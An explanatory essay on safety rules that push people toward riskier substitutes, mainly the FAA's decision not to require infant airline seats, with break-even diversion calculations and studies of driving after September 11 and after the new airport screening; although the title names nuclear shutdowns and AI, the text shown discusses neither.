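# Safety rules that push activity to riskier substitutes: infant airline seats, nuclear shutdowns and AI

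## How a safety rule can raise total risk

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap without a ticket. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, have both pressed for a rule requiring every such child to ride in a child restraint system, a car-type seat or harness that holds a small child in an aircraft seat. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, agrees that a baby is safer in one but has refused to require it. Families would have to buy the baby a ticket, so some would drive instead, which is much more dangerous than flying. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimates that the rule would add 72 deaths over ten years.

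The same thing can happen whenever a rule makes an activity safer but also more expensive, scarcer or slower to become available. In the airline example, the regulated activity is flying with an infant. Some people then switch to a substitute, and the share of the regulated activity that moves there because of the rule is the diversion rate. Others go without, as when a family cancels a visit or a patient takes no medicine.

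Infant seat rules push families toward a riskier substitute by raising the fare, while some other rules ban the safer option outright. After the mad cow disease scandal, regulators in England feared that reusable surgical instruments might pass the human form of the disease between tonsil patients, though this was only ever a statistical possibility. They ordered surgeons to switch to disposable instruments. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) reports several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death before the regulators reversed the order less than a year later.

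The harm from delay is harder to notice, because the people it affects carry on as before. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine works before they may sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the wait harmed patients far more than the protection helped them, as Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* recounts. The substitute in that case is the older treatment.

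An offsetting risk is any danger that a safety measure creates or increases while it reduces another. Diversion is a common source of offsetting risk, but a measure can also do harm without anyone switching to a substitute. For example, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children in the United States by 1997, according to figures cited in Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*.

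### Counting the deaths

Measure every risk in deaths per unit of activity, say per million trips. Before the rule, the regulated activity has risk r. The rule cuts that risk by Δ. A share d of the activity moves to a substitute with risk s. A share c goes without, and the people in that group face risk g, whatever it may be. Everybody else carries on and gets the safer version. Then

**Deaths averted = (1 − d − c)Δ + d(r − s) + c(r − g)**

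The first term is the gain to those who stay with the regulated activity. The second is the change for those who switch, and it is negative whenever the substitute is more dangerous than the regulated activity was before the rule. The third, for those who give up the activity without a substitute, can be positive or negative. A family that cancels its trip and stays home avoids the small risk of a flight and takes on almost no new risk, so it is safer. A patient who goes without a drug may face a g far above r. If the total is below zero, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents.

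Δ is a net figure, with airbag deaths already subtracted. d counts only the switches that the rule causes, so it excludes families who would have driven without the rule. s is the risk to the people who switch, who may be better or worse drivers than average.

Suppose for a moment that nobody goes without, so that c = 0. Setting the total to zero gives (1 − d)Δ = d(s − r), and solving for d gives the break-even diversion, the diversion rate at which the deaths a rule causes equal the deaths it prevents:

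**Break-even diversion = Δ / (Δ + s − r)**

The denominator is the protection one traveller loses by switching plus the extra danger of the substitute.

In an invented example, an activity causes r = 2 deaths per million trips, a rule cuts this by Δ = 1, and the substitute causes s = 11. The rule breaks even when 1 / (1 + 11 − 2), or 10%, of trips move to the substitute. In a million trips, the rule then prevents 0.9 deaths among the 900,000 that stay and adds 0.9 among the 100,000 that move, so each trip that moves cancels the gain from nine that stay. If 20% move, the rule causes one extra death per million trips, as many as it would have prevented if nobody had moved.

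If another 10% of trips don't happen and those people stay safely at home, with g close to zero, the break-even rises only from 10% to 11%. People who stay home therefore do little to offset the added risk when a rule sends others to a riskier substitute, at least if the regulated activity was already fairly safe.

If the substitute is no more dangerous than the regulated activity was before the rule (s no greater than r), the rule cannot raise total risk, however many people switch. If the substitute is more dangerous, the break-even share is at most r / s, because a rule cannot remove more risk than the activity had (Δ cannot exceed r). In the invented case, even a rule that removed all the risk from the regulated activity would raise total risk if more than 2 in 11 trips moved to the substitute.

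### Less risk left to remove

That ceiling explains why the problem is worst for activities that are already safe. Keep the substitute at 11 deaths per million trips and let the rule always halve the risk of the regulated activity:

| Original risk r | Cut in risk Δ | Break-even diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09% |

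In every row, the rule removes half the danger of the regulated activity. As that activity gets safer, the rule removes less risk, while each person who switches still faces the full risk of the substitute. If the substitute became safer at the same pace, the break-even would not move, because only the ratio of the two risks matters.

*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) calculates this break-even for infant seats. The unit is one boarding by a family of three with a child under two. US airlines had 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings from 1982 to 2001. Only 30% of those deaths happened in crashes that anyone survived, which are the only crashes where a child seat can help. The paper assumes that in these crashes a strapped-in baby has half the risk of other passengers, and a baby on a lap has 2.5 times the risk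 of a strapped-in one, or 1.25 times that of other passengers. So Δ is 27.7 × 0.3 × (1.25 − 0.5), or about 6.2 deaths per 100 million boardings.

Newman and colleagues assumed 300 extra miles of driving for each boarding avoided. They started from the national rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, raised it by half because a family puts more people in the car, and then multiplied by roughly 0.3 because the drivers would be sober, about thirty and often on good highways. That puts s at about 198. A family that flies with the baby strapped in faces a risk, r − Δ, of about 83, or 27.7 for each of three passengers. The break-even is then 6.2 / (198 − 83), or 5.4%, which matches the base-case figure in their paper.

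The answer is so low because the numerator is small and because the seat protects one baby, while the drive endangers the baby, both parents and other people on the road.

The 5.4% limit depends heavily on the inputs. If each diverted boarding leads to an average of 200 miles of driving, about 13% of families could switch before the rule did net harm. If these parents drive no more safely than the average American, the limit drops to about 1%. The risk of flying depends on the number of flights, not the distance, so below about 135 miles driving is safer and switching does no harm. Newman and colleagues put the limit at 5% to 10% and thought a figure above 15% unlikely.

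Those calculations used the crash record of the 1980s and 1990s. By 2011, according to the FAA, airline deaths had fallen from 25 per 100 million occupants in 1987–1994 to 0.3 in the latest four years. Replacing 27.7 with 0.3 and changing nothing else lowers the break-even to about 0.03%, or one family in 3,000. That figure deserves little weight by itself, because airline crashes are so rare that a four-year rate is largely luck, and because the roads had become safer too. But the break-even is still below 1% if flying is ten times as risky as that rate and driving is half as risky as before.

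### Risk compensation is something else

Diversion differs from risk compensation, in which people keep doing the same thing but less carefully. The usual example is driving. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded to new safety devices by taking more risks. An article of his from the same year, as Chicago Booth summarises it, put total road deaths at about the level they would have reached without the devices, because more pedestrians and cyclists died. Drivers in this account don't switch to a more dangerous activity, so d in the formula is zero and the whole effect is a smaller Δ than the engineers expected. The claim that extra risk-taking cancels the protection has not held up well. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but much too little to do so. The size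 of the effect is still in dispute. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that most studies rely on police accident reports, which leave out every driver who avoided a crash. Researchers studying diversion have a different problem, because they must find out what people did instead.

### Where the analysis comes from

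The "risk-risk" method grew out of a dispute over food additives. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, barred any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk and whatever its benefits. According to Lave and Romer (1981), in *A Survey of Safety Levels in Federal Regulation*, the FDA proposed the method because the clause seemed to require actions that would cause more deaths than they prevented.

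Lave and Romer use the example of sodium nitrite, the salt that gives bacon and ham their colour. Nitrite forms compounds that cause cancer in laboratory animals, and one such compound in cooked bacon was estimated to cause about ten cancers a year in the United States. Nitrite also stops the bacterium that causes botulism, and commercially cured meat there had caused no botulism deaths for decades. Because nitrite had no replacement, a ban would have prevented a few cancers but caused an unknown number of botulism poisonings. Lave and Romer had little confidence in either estimate.

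Lester Lave, an economist at the Brookings Institution and Carnegie-Mellon University, set out the same frameworks that year in a book, *The Strategy of Social Regulation*. Lave and Romer compared eight ways of making regulatory decisions, and weighing one risk against another was one of only two that no agency then used. They thought it more rational than banning all risk but too narrow to base regulation on, because it leaves out cost, taste and convenience.

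Graham and Wiener (1995) gave the idea its present form in *Risk vs. Risk*, a set of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They distinguished the "target risk", which a regulator sets out to reduce, from the "countervailing risk", which offsets that reduction. Viscusi (1994), in *Risk-Risk Analysis*, also applies the term "risk-risk" to deaths that follow when the cost of regulation leaves people poorer. The formula above does not count those deaths.

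Critics say that the standard examples are weak and that the method overlooks side benefits, the good effects a rule has beyond its intended one. The method's own advocates have been fairly modest about how often rules backfire. Whipple wrote in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that nobody knew how common such cases were, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without conspicuously shifting risk. Wiener thought three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, but he admitted this was hard to test because the data were limited and nobody could observe the same country without the rules.

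## How the FAA calculated that infant seats would cost lives

An adult may hold a child under two for the whole flight, including takeoff and landing. Once children turn two, they must have a seat and a seat belt. Parents may instead strap a baby into a child restraint system, but it needs its own seat, and the airline may make them buy a ticket, as the FAA explained in *Child Restraint Systems* (1996).

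Parents may not tie the baby to themselves. British regulators allowed a "belly belt", which goes round the child's waist and loops onto the adult's seat belt. When FAA researchers crash-tested one in 1994, the dummy child hit the seat in front hard, and they warned that the adult's body could fold forward and crush a real child. Kaufman (2026), in *Allow Carriers on Planes*, objects that the researchers never tested a baby held in a parent's arms. Kaufman would like the FAA to lift its ban on wearing cloth baby carriers at takeoff and landing. The lap rule was still in force in September 2026, and Kaufman calls it a favourite example of thoughtful rulemaking.

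### From the 1995 report to the 2005 refusal

The FAA analysed a seat requirement in 1990 and 1993. Congress ordered another study in 1994 and received the results in 1995. Peggy Gilligan, an FAA official, presented them at a hearing in August 1996, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the transcript as *H.R. 1309, Child Safety Restraint Systems Requirement on Commercial Aircraft* (1997). She testified that nine babies on adults' laps had died in crashes over ten years and that restraints might have saved five of them. The FAA projected that restraints would save at most five babies over the next decade. This maximum assumed that restraints worked fully in aircraft, but manufacturers had not yet produced such restraints for all young children.

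Requiring infant seats would have cost each family an average of about $200 more per trip. If airlines charged full fare for the baby, the FAA expected 27% of these families to keep flying, 53% to stay home and 20% to travel some other way. Because of that 20%, it projected a net increase of 82 deaths over ten years. Even if the baby's seat cost a quarter of the full fare, the FAA expected 17 more deaths. Only free seats would have avoided an increase, and the agency had no power to make airlines provide them.

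The FAA based its $190,000 study on published research and a panel of experts, and did not ask any passengers what they would do. Peter DeFazio, a congressman from Oregon, called the result "gobbledegook" and said a decent survey would have cost a fraction as much. Newman and colleagues, the paediatric researchers whose break-even calculation appears above, later doubted that a survey would settle much, since parents might not do what they said they would.

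Gilligan also explained why the FAA seldom counts diversion to driving. Most of its safety rules add a few cents to a ticket because every passenger shares the cost. The infant-seat rule would have put the whole cost on a small group of families, many of them young and short of money.

The FAA nevertheless came close to requiring the seats. In February 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety recommended restraints for all children under 40 pounds and 40 inches, and a year later the agency asked for public comment in a notice titled, like its 1996 rule, *Child Restraint Systems* (1998). Its questions were mostly about engineering. Rear-facing seats, for babies under 20 pounds, had done well in the 1994 crash tests, but six of the eight forward-facing models had let the dummy's head hit something with enough force to risk serious injury. This was partly because aircraft seat belts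 don't hold a car seat back quickly enough. Fewer than one in five airliner seats had belt anchors positioned so that the belt would.

In December 1999 the FAA announced that it would make child restraints compulsory. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in *Institute Attacks FAA Child Restraint Mandate As Deadly* (1999) that the agency had long known such a rule would kill people. Newman and colleagues still expected a formal proposal when they wrote their paper, but none came. In *Safer Children*, the campaign site PlaneSafe blames the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations and held that the benefits did not justify the cost.

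In August 2005 the FAA gave up on a seat rule and withdrew its 1998 notice in the Federal Register (2005). It said a rule would divert families to the roads, and again cited the 1995 report. In *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft* (2005), an aviation lawyer writing for the law firm Shackelford complained that the agency had shown that driving was more dangerous than flying, which nobody disputed, but had offered no evidence that a seat rule would make families drive. The lawyer suspected pressure from the airlines. That suspicion fits poorly with the record, because the airlines' trade association had petitioned for compulsory restraints in 1990 and withdrew the petition five years later at the FAA's request.

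### The 2011 calculation

The FAA redid the whole sum in December 2011 and showed its working, so anyone can repeat it.

The FAA first counted the lives that seats might save. It reviewed airline accidents from October 1979 to August 2011 and found three babies whom a restraint would have saved. The first died at Denver in 1987, when a DC-9 crashed on takeoff in snow. The second died at Sioux City in 1989, when a DC-10 broke up on landing and parents lost hold of two of the four babies on board. A passenger went back into the burning wreck and rescued one, but the other died from the smoke. The third died at Charlotte in 1994, in the back rows, where everybody else survived.

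No preventable infant death had occurred in the 17 years since, although in 1995 the FAA had projected up to five a decade. The agency now allowed for one life saved every ten to fifteen years, close to the average rate of preventable deaths over the whole 32 years. That looks fairly generous because crash rates had fallen steeply over the period, though the number of babies flying had also grown.

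The FAA then estimated the number of families. It forecast an average of 787 million domestic passengers a year over the following decade. About 1% would be babies on laps, or roughly 8 million a year and 80 million over the decade. The average party was 2.2 people plus the baby, so a ticket for the baby would raise the cost of the trip by 1 / 2.2, or 45%.

To estimate how many passengers would drive instead of flying, the FAA first excluded trips that can't be made by road, such as flights to Hawaii, and trips of 1,500 miles or more. It divided the remaining 74% of passengers into four groups by trip distance and assumed that a certain share of each group would drive.

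| Trip length (miles) | Share of air trips | Assumed diversion rate | Family trips diverted in ten years | Median trip (miles) | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 21.9% | 33.3% | 5.8 million | 347 | 2.0 billion |
| 500–749 | 14.7% | 22% | 2.6 million | 618 | 1.6 billion |
| 750–999 | 17.7% | 15% | 2.1 million | 883 | 1.9 billion |
| 1,000–1,499 | 19.8% | 5% | 0.8 million | 1,134 | 0.9 billion |
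| All four | 74% | | 11.3 million | | 6.4 billion |

In the first row, 80 million × 21.9% × 33.3% gives 5.8 million trips, which total 2 billion miles at 347 miles each. The 11.3 million diverted trips are 14.2% of the 80 million.

The last input is the risk of death per mile driven. The FAA began with cars and other light vehicles on Interstate highways, where there were 14.2 deaths per billion vehicle-miles in rural areas and 5.5 in urban ones. About two-thirds of the network is rural, so the average is 11.4. The FAA doubled this to 22.8 because a family car carries 3.2 people, twice the usual number, then reduced it to 21 because passengers die less often than drivers. It multiplied the result by 0.53, reasoning that parents drink and speed less with children in the car, which gave 11.1. A small addition for pedestrians and cyclists brought the rate to 11.3.

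Multiplying 6.4 billion miles by 11.3 deaths per billion miles gives 72 deaths, compared with about one life saved. Over fifteen years, the same method gives 115 deaths.

The FAA also estimated serious injuries. American roads had 85 of these for every death, so 72 deaths would mean about 6,100 in ten years. The FAA reduced that to 1,400 to allow for the safer roads and drivers. The 72 deaths already include both allowances, so it is hard to see how the agency arrived at the lower number.

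### Checking the inputs

The whole result depends on the diversion rates, which are assumptions. The FAA did not derive the starting rate of one-third. It observed that 95% of all trips under 500 miles already go by road and judged that one-third "may err on the low side". It then scaled the next two rates to road's share of trips. That share falls from 95% to 62% in the second band, so the diversion rate falls from 33% to 22%. The same method gives 15% in the third band. It would give 11% in the fourth, but the FAA used 5%. With 11%, the total would have been about 84 deaths.

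The reasoning behind the scaling is also doubtful. Almost everyone travelling 300 miles drives, so the few families who fly may be unusually unlikely to switch to driving, perhaps because they are in a hurry or connecting to a longer flight. The FAA acknowledged that such families may fly for convenience or urgency, but it kept the rates. It also quoted research in which a 10% rise in fares on short routes cut flying by about 17%, but it didn't calculate any of its four rates from that.

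The 45% increase is also open to question. Most large American airlines introduced half-price tickets for infants in 1997, and at half price the increase would be 23%. But the FAA thought airlines had little reason to offer discounts, since their planes were 83% full.

None of this changes whether the rule does net harm unless the true diversion rate is tiny. If 14.2% of families switching causes 72 deaths, then one death corresponds to 14.2% / 72, or about 0.2%. The rule therefore does net harm if more than one family in 500 drives instead of flying, assuming the same mix of distances. Even if the FAA overestimated diversion 50-fold, the rule would still cause more deaths than it prevented.

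The FAA also made a clear mistake in calculating the risk per mile. It attributed its factor of 0.53 for family drivers to Newman and colleagues, but in their paper 0.53 is the factor for driving on rural interstates. The factors for the drivers are 0.7 for being about thirty years old and 0.6 for not drinking, which multiply to 0.42. Because the FAA had started from interstate death rates, it adjusted for the safer roads twice and never made its intended adjustment for the drivers.

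Using 0.42 instead of 0.53 lowers the rate from 11.3 to about 9.0 deaths per billion miles, and the total from 72 deaths to roughly 57. Neither the FAA nor Newman and colleagues published the figure of 57, which is recalculated from their two documents. The change raises the break-even only from 0.2% to 0.25%.

Two further corrections would lower the total. Newman and colleagues allowed more than the FAA did for the lower risk to passengers, counting a family of three as 2.4 people. Adjusting the FAA's 3.2 people in the same way lowers the total to about 50. If the FAA's passenger forecast counts boardings, as airline statistics usually do, a journey with a connection counts as two trips. Newman and colleagues assumed 2.5 boardings per round trip, which would lower the total by another fifth, to about 40.

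Some errors in the estimate of 72 deaths are harder to measure. Roads are longer than flight paths, which would raise the number, but a family that drives all the way skips the drive to the airport, which would lower it. Even if the number were 40, the added road deaths would cancel out the lives saved once about one family in 280 (under 0.4%) switched to driving. The FAA similarly wrote that the comparison would remain prohibitive even if it had overstated the deaths three-fold or five-fold.

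### Why Newman and colleagues found a higher limit

Newman and colleagues did not estimate how many families would drive. Their break-even of 5.4% assumes that seats would prevent 0.4 deaths a year, but the number could be as low as 0.05 or as high as 1.6, depending on how much a seat helps in a crash.

That limit is 27 times the FAA's, mostly because flying was much more dangerous in the years they studied. Airline deaths fell from 27.7 per 100 million boardings in their data to 0.3 in the FAA's.

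That difference affects the calculation in two ways. A higher crash rate gives seats more chances to save lives. Newman and colleagues estimated that seats would save 6.2 babies per 100 million boardings, while the FAA's figure of one life in 80 million trips is 1.25 per 100 million. A higher crash rate also lowers the net risk of switching to the car, because the family avoids the risk of the flight. In the data for 1982–2001, that avoided risk offset about 40% of the danger of the drive. The FAA did not subtract it in 2011, but at the newer crash rate it would have been negligible.

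Together these two effects account for a factor of almost nine. The remaining factor of about three comes from longer drives and a higher risk per mile. The FAA's average diverted trip is 564 miles, compared with 300 extra miles per boarding in the earlier paper, and its risk is 11.3 deaths per billion miles, compared with 6.6. Correcting the driver factor and the passenger allowance would lower the FAA's rate to about 7.8, removing most of the disagreement about risk per mile.

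Newman and colleagues probably overstated the benefit as well. Their estimate of 0.4 preventable deaths a year is about four times the rate in the FAA's accident review, which found three in 32 years. Smaller passenger numbers in the 1980s explain some of the difference. But at 0.4 a year, about three preventable deaths would have been expected between the paper's publication in October 2003 and August 2011, and there were none.

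They had warned that the estimate relied on car crashes for lack of data from planes. Impact causes only about 60% of deaths in survivable air crashes. Heat, smoke and fumes cause most of the rest, and a child seat presumably protects less against those. A seat might still help indirectly by keeping a baby where a parent can find it in the smoke.

| Calculation | Deaths prevented in ten years | Diversion rate assumed | Added deaths in ten years | Break-even diversion |
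|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 1995 | up to 5 | 20% | 82 (net) | about 1% |
| Newman and colleagues, 2003 | 4 | none | not estimated | 5.4% |
| FAA, 2011 | about 1 | 14.2% | 72 | 0.2% |
| FAA, 2011, with the driver factor corrected | about 1 | 14.2% | 57 | 0.25% |

The break-even for 1995 is a rough division of the FAA's published totals, because the agency had not given full details of its method, as Newman and colleagues noted. Their own model gave a result close to the FAA's 82 when they assumed that 20% of families drove and that those parents were no safer than the average driver. The National Transportation Safety Board thought 20% was too high. Even so, the lowest estimate of diversion in the table is well above the highest break-even.

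### The price of a life saved, and lives nobody can identify

Newman and colleagues calculated what the rule would cost if every family paid for a seat and nobody drove instead. At $200 a round trip, 2.6 million round trips a year would cost $520 million. Dividing that by the 0.4 deaths prevented each year gives **$1.3 billion for each death prevented**. With the FAA's later figure of one life saved in a decade, the cost would be $5.2 billion for each death prevented.

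At $20 a trip, the rule would still cost about $4.3 million for each year of life saved, more than 60 times the median for 132 other ways of preventing fatal injuries. It would have to cost each family 25 cents per round trip to bring that figure down to $50,000. The American Academy of Pediatrics had dismissed the worry about driving because "no data support this argument". Newman and colleagues disagreed, but they did not call for more research because they thought there was almost no chance that better data would change the conclusion.

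David Bishai, a health economist at Johns Hopkins, wrote an editorial, *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes* (2003), to accompany their paper. He called compulsory infant seats the most expensive life-saving measure on record, even if no families switched to driving. He wrote that parents would spend $200 to lower their baby's risk of death by 8.3 in 100 million. The 8.3 seems to be a slip, because it is the average passenger's risk of dying in a survivable crash on one flight. With the paper's own inputs, the seat lowers the risk by 6.2 in 100 million per boarding and about 16 in 100 million per round trip. Bishai's point still holds, since the same $200 could do more to protect against drowning, choking or car crashes.

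Bishai also suspected that airlines would welcome the rule, because they cannot charge for a baby while the law lets it sit on a lap free. But an FAA official had told the 1996 hearing that airlines would lose almost $1 billion under the rule if they charged full fare for babies, because so many families would stop flying.

Bishai thought the two sides agreed on most of the arithmetic but disagreed about what philosophers call statistical lives, the lives a policy will predictably cost among people nobody can name in advance. Most people would rather save a particular person in danger than a larger number of unknown people, a preference called the "rule of rescue". Bishai quoted the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the writer Wesley Smith, who accused the FAA of protecting "theoretical children driving in cars" at the expense of real ones on planes.

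The 1996 hearing shows how strongly people can respond to the death of a known child. Jan Brown-Lohr, the chief flight attendant on the plane that crashed at Sioux City, had followed procedure and told parents to put their babies on the floor before the landing. Outside the wreck, she stopped a mother from going back in to look for her 22-month-old son, who had been on the floor and was dead. She asked the committee which official would explain highway statistics to a parent like that.

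Bishai answered that babies in cars are just as real: "they really crash—they really die". But nobody at the scene of a road accident can tell that the parents would have flown if it had cost $100 less, so people in aviation never learn who the child was. Bishai did not think a government could just ignore the rule of rescue, because values can shape policy without being rational. In the editorial, he instead urged child advocates to look for ways to protect babies in the air that put as few families as possible on the road.

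## Whether travellers really switch from planes to cars

The FAA's estimate of 72 added deaths depends on its assumption about how many families would drive because a baby's ticket cost too much. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but cannot make rules, has never accepted that assumption. It has pressed the FAA about babies on laps since 1979. At first it asked for research and for permission to use car seats on planes. In 1990 it asked the FAA to require them, and it asked again in 1995, after the Charlotte crash.

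Barry Sweedler of the NTSB told the 1996 hearing that airlines would never let so many price-sensitive customers leave without responding. He quoted the airlines' trade association, which had said in 1990 that carriers would offer families an acceptable fare rather than lose them. The FAA's Peggy Gilligan pointed out that no airline had yet committed to such a fare, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Sweedler also doubted that advice to parents would be enough. Only about 15% of children had ridden properly restrained in cars before the states required it, and up to 80% did afterwards.

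In January 2004, about 19 months before formally withdrawing its notice, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not propose a rule. The NTSB's staff then searched the historical record for signs that travellers had switched from planes to cars.

### Why annual totals cannot show it

The staff compared the number of domestic air passengers in each year from 1980 to 2002 with the miles driven and the deaths in cars and light trucks. Flying declined in 1981, when air traffic controllers went on strike, in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, and in 2001 and 2002. Road deaths fell by 3.5% in 1981 and by 5.9% in 1991, though one might expect them to have risen if those passengers had driven instead.

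From 2000 to 2002 the airlines lost 56.4 million passengers, or 8.3%, while road deaths rose by just over 1%. Deaths of children under five in vehicles fell from 539 to 472, or 12.4%, although the number of young children grew. The NTSB staff concluded that even in extreme cases a link between less flying and more road deaths was "not clearly apparent". According to the NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004), the Board then voted to rate the FAA's response unacceptable and, against its staff's advice, kept the issue on its "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements.

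These totals are too coarse to test the FAA's claim. The FAA predicted about 7 extra deaths a year among people of all ages, while tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. If the total is 30,000, a 3.5% fall like the one in 1981 would mean about 1,000 fewer deaths. Perhaps two of the 7 extra deaths would be babies, but deaths among children under five fell by 26 in one year and 41 in the next.

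Even the sharp drop in flying after September 11 was small compared with ordinary road traffic. The staff estimated that driving rose 4% from 2000 to 2002, or about 100 billion miles, which implies a total of about 2,500 billion miles a year. If every lost air passenger had driven 300 miles instead, the distance Newman and colleagues assumed, that would have added 17 billion miles, or 0.7%. A 0.7% rise in road deaths would be hard to detect, because the number of deaths changes by several percent in some years.

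Recessions make the comparison less reliable, because people cut back on both kinds of travel. The United States was in recession during part of 1981, 1991 and 2001. According to *COVID Lockdowns, Social Distancing, and Fatal Car Crashes*, traffic fell in all ten American recessions between the Second World War and the pandemic, and deaths per mile fell in eight of them. So road deaths would probably have dropped in 1981 and 1991 whatever air passengers did. To measure the effect of the lost flights, we would have to compare road deaths with what they would have been in the same recession without that loss, and annual totals don't show that.

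### Driving after September 11, 2001

Flying dropped so suddenly after the September 11 attacks that researchers could look at months of data instead of years. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) that people dread rare events that kill many at once, and that many Americans therefore drove instead of flying. Using federal road data for the last three months of 2001, he estimated that this switch killed more people than the total number of passengers on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the period to twelve months and estimated about 1,600 extra deaths, six times the 256 people killed aboard the planes.

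Both numbers are the difference between actual deaths and the number expected from earlier years, so they also include the effects of anything else unusual about that period.

People who drive instead of flying would spend most of the trip on rural interstates, but *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying* (Sivak and Flannagan, 2004) found that the extra road deaths after 9/11 came mainly on local roads. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered a disproportionate share of them. In the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving*, Sivak calls this further evidence against a simple shift from planes to interstates. Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that Americans had not driven more at all, and that deaths had risen only in the Northeast, where stress had made people drive worse.

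The claim about miles looks wrong. In the last three months of 2001, people in the average state drove 27 more miles a month than a year earlier, compared with a usual increase of 10. The increase was larger in states with more highway per inhabitant, which fits the idea that people were driving long trips instead of flying.

But the extra miles explain only a small part of the extra deaths. Road deaths in the average state rose by 1.11 per million people per month, compared with a usual fall of 0.24, so the excess was 1.35. At the national rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 extra miles per person should cause about 0.26 deaths per million people, or a fifth of the excess. This calculation is rough and gives small states the same weight as large ones, but it suggests that most of the extra deaths came from more dangerous driving, or from something unrelated to flying. Deaths per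 mile did rise by about 4% that autumn, after falling in the two previous years.

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) give the most careful estimate of the extra road deaths after the attacks, in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*. They controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions, and for deaths in commercial vehicles, since truckers do not choose between driving and flying. They attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and up to 2,300 in total as the effect faded.

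Their estimate of total deaths changed a good deal between drafts. In March 2005 The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported it as 1,200, and another version of the paper gave 344 deaths a month and about 2,170 in all. The monthly figure is fairly stable, but the total depends on how long the effect lasted, which is harder to estimate.

### A safety measure that slowed passengers down

Infant fares would not frighten people as the attacks did, so a closer parallel is airport security, which made flying slower for the sake of safety. Before the attacks, only about 5% of checked bags were screened. Congress ordered the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to screen all of them by the end of 2002, and the agency started at different airports on different dates. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) used those dates as a natural experiment.

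They used a 10% sample of domestic airline tickets from 1999 to 2003 to compare the change in passengers at airports that had begun screening with the change at airports that had not. New York's Kennedy airport, for example, began in October 2002, while they date Atlanta's start to January 2003. As a check, they looked at passengers who were changing planes. These passengers flew on the same aircraft from the same airport, but their bags had already been screened at the airport where they started. If something else, such as building work, was driving passengers away from an airport, the number of connecting passengers should have fallen too.

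| Passengers | All airports | 50 busiest airports |
|---|---|---|
| Starting their trip | −6.3% (2.5) | −9.5% (2.4) |
| Starting a trip under 500 miles | −11.6% (3.6) | −15.7% (4.9) |
| Changing planes | +4.6% (4.4) | +3.8% (6.2) |
| Starting their journey home | −2.6% (3.2) | −3.7% (3.6) |

The percentages are approximate, with standard errors in brackets. A 6.3% fall with a standard error of 2.5 points means the true figure is probably between about 1% and 11%. The fall is clear only among passengers starting a trip, and changes in fares and the number of flights do not explain it. People going home also went through the new screening, but they already held a return ticket.

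Air travel fell more on short trips, which suggests that people drove instead, because a car is a realistic alternative to a 300-mile flight but a poor one to a 2,000-mile flight. This evidence is indirect because the study used ticket data and did not observe what people did when they stopped flying.

Blalock and colleagues checked whether a wait at the airport could plausibly cause a 6% fall in flying by putting a price on travellers' time. They had no measurement of the delay, so they assumed 30 minutes. At $25 an hour, the delay was worth $12.50, or 3.8% of the $330 that a typical one-way journey cost in fare and time. Earlier research suggested that a 1% rise in cost reduces flying by at least 1.6%, which gives a fall of about 6%. A 15-minute delay would give a fall of only 3%.

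They then estimated road deaths. A 6.3% fall meant 3.2 million fewer air trips in the last quarter of 2002, or 8.6 million fewer boardings at 2.7 boardings per trip. Their earlier work on the aftermath of the attacks had found 15 extra driving deaths for each million boardings lost, which gave 129 extra deaths in those three months. They called this a very rough approximation.

The estimate of extra road deaths is probably much too high. It assumes 15 deaths for every million lost boardings. At 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, each lost boarding would have to add an average of 1,000 miles of driving, even though some of these people must have stayed at home. The figure of 15 comes from the months after the September 11 attacks, when most of the extra road deaths seem to have had some cause other than extra miles. If each lost boarding had led to 300 miles of driving, the same method would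 give about 39 deaths. The calculation also applies the full effect of screening to a quarter in which, by the paper's own dating, 33 of the 50 busiest airports had not yet started screening.

People who cite the study have often claimed more than it found. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an essay that puts the toll of airport security at "500 or more extra road fatalities per year". That figure looks like 129 multiplied by four. But Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect beyond the first quarter of 2003, and they expected passengers to return gradually as airports adapted.

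*On the Impacts of September 11th on Intercity Passenger Travel* models travellers' choices on three intercity routes. In that model, cutting the average inspection time to one hour would raise the airlines' share of travel from about 32% to 41%, and cutting it to half an hour would raise the share to 46%.

### What this says about families with babies

The studies after September 11 should not be used to predict how many families would die because of an infant fare. Much of the rise in road deaths after the attacks seems to have come from drivers being in shock, which a parent annoyed by a $200 ticket would not be. People who avoid one kind of transport also don't always drive instead. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise.

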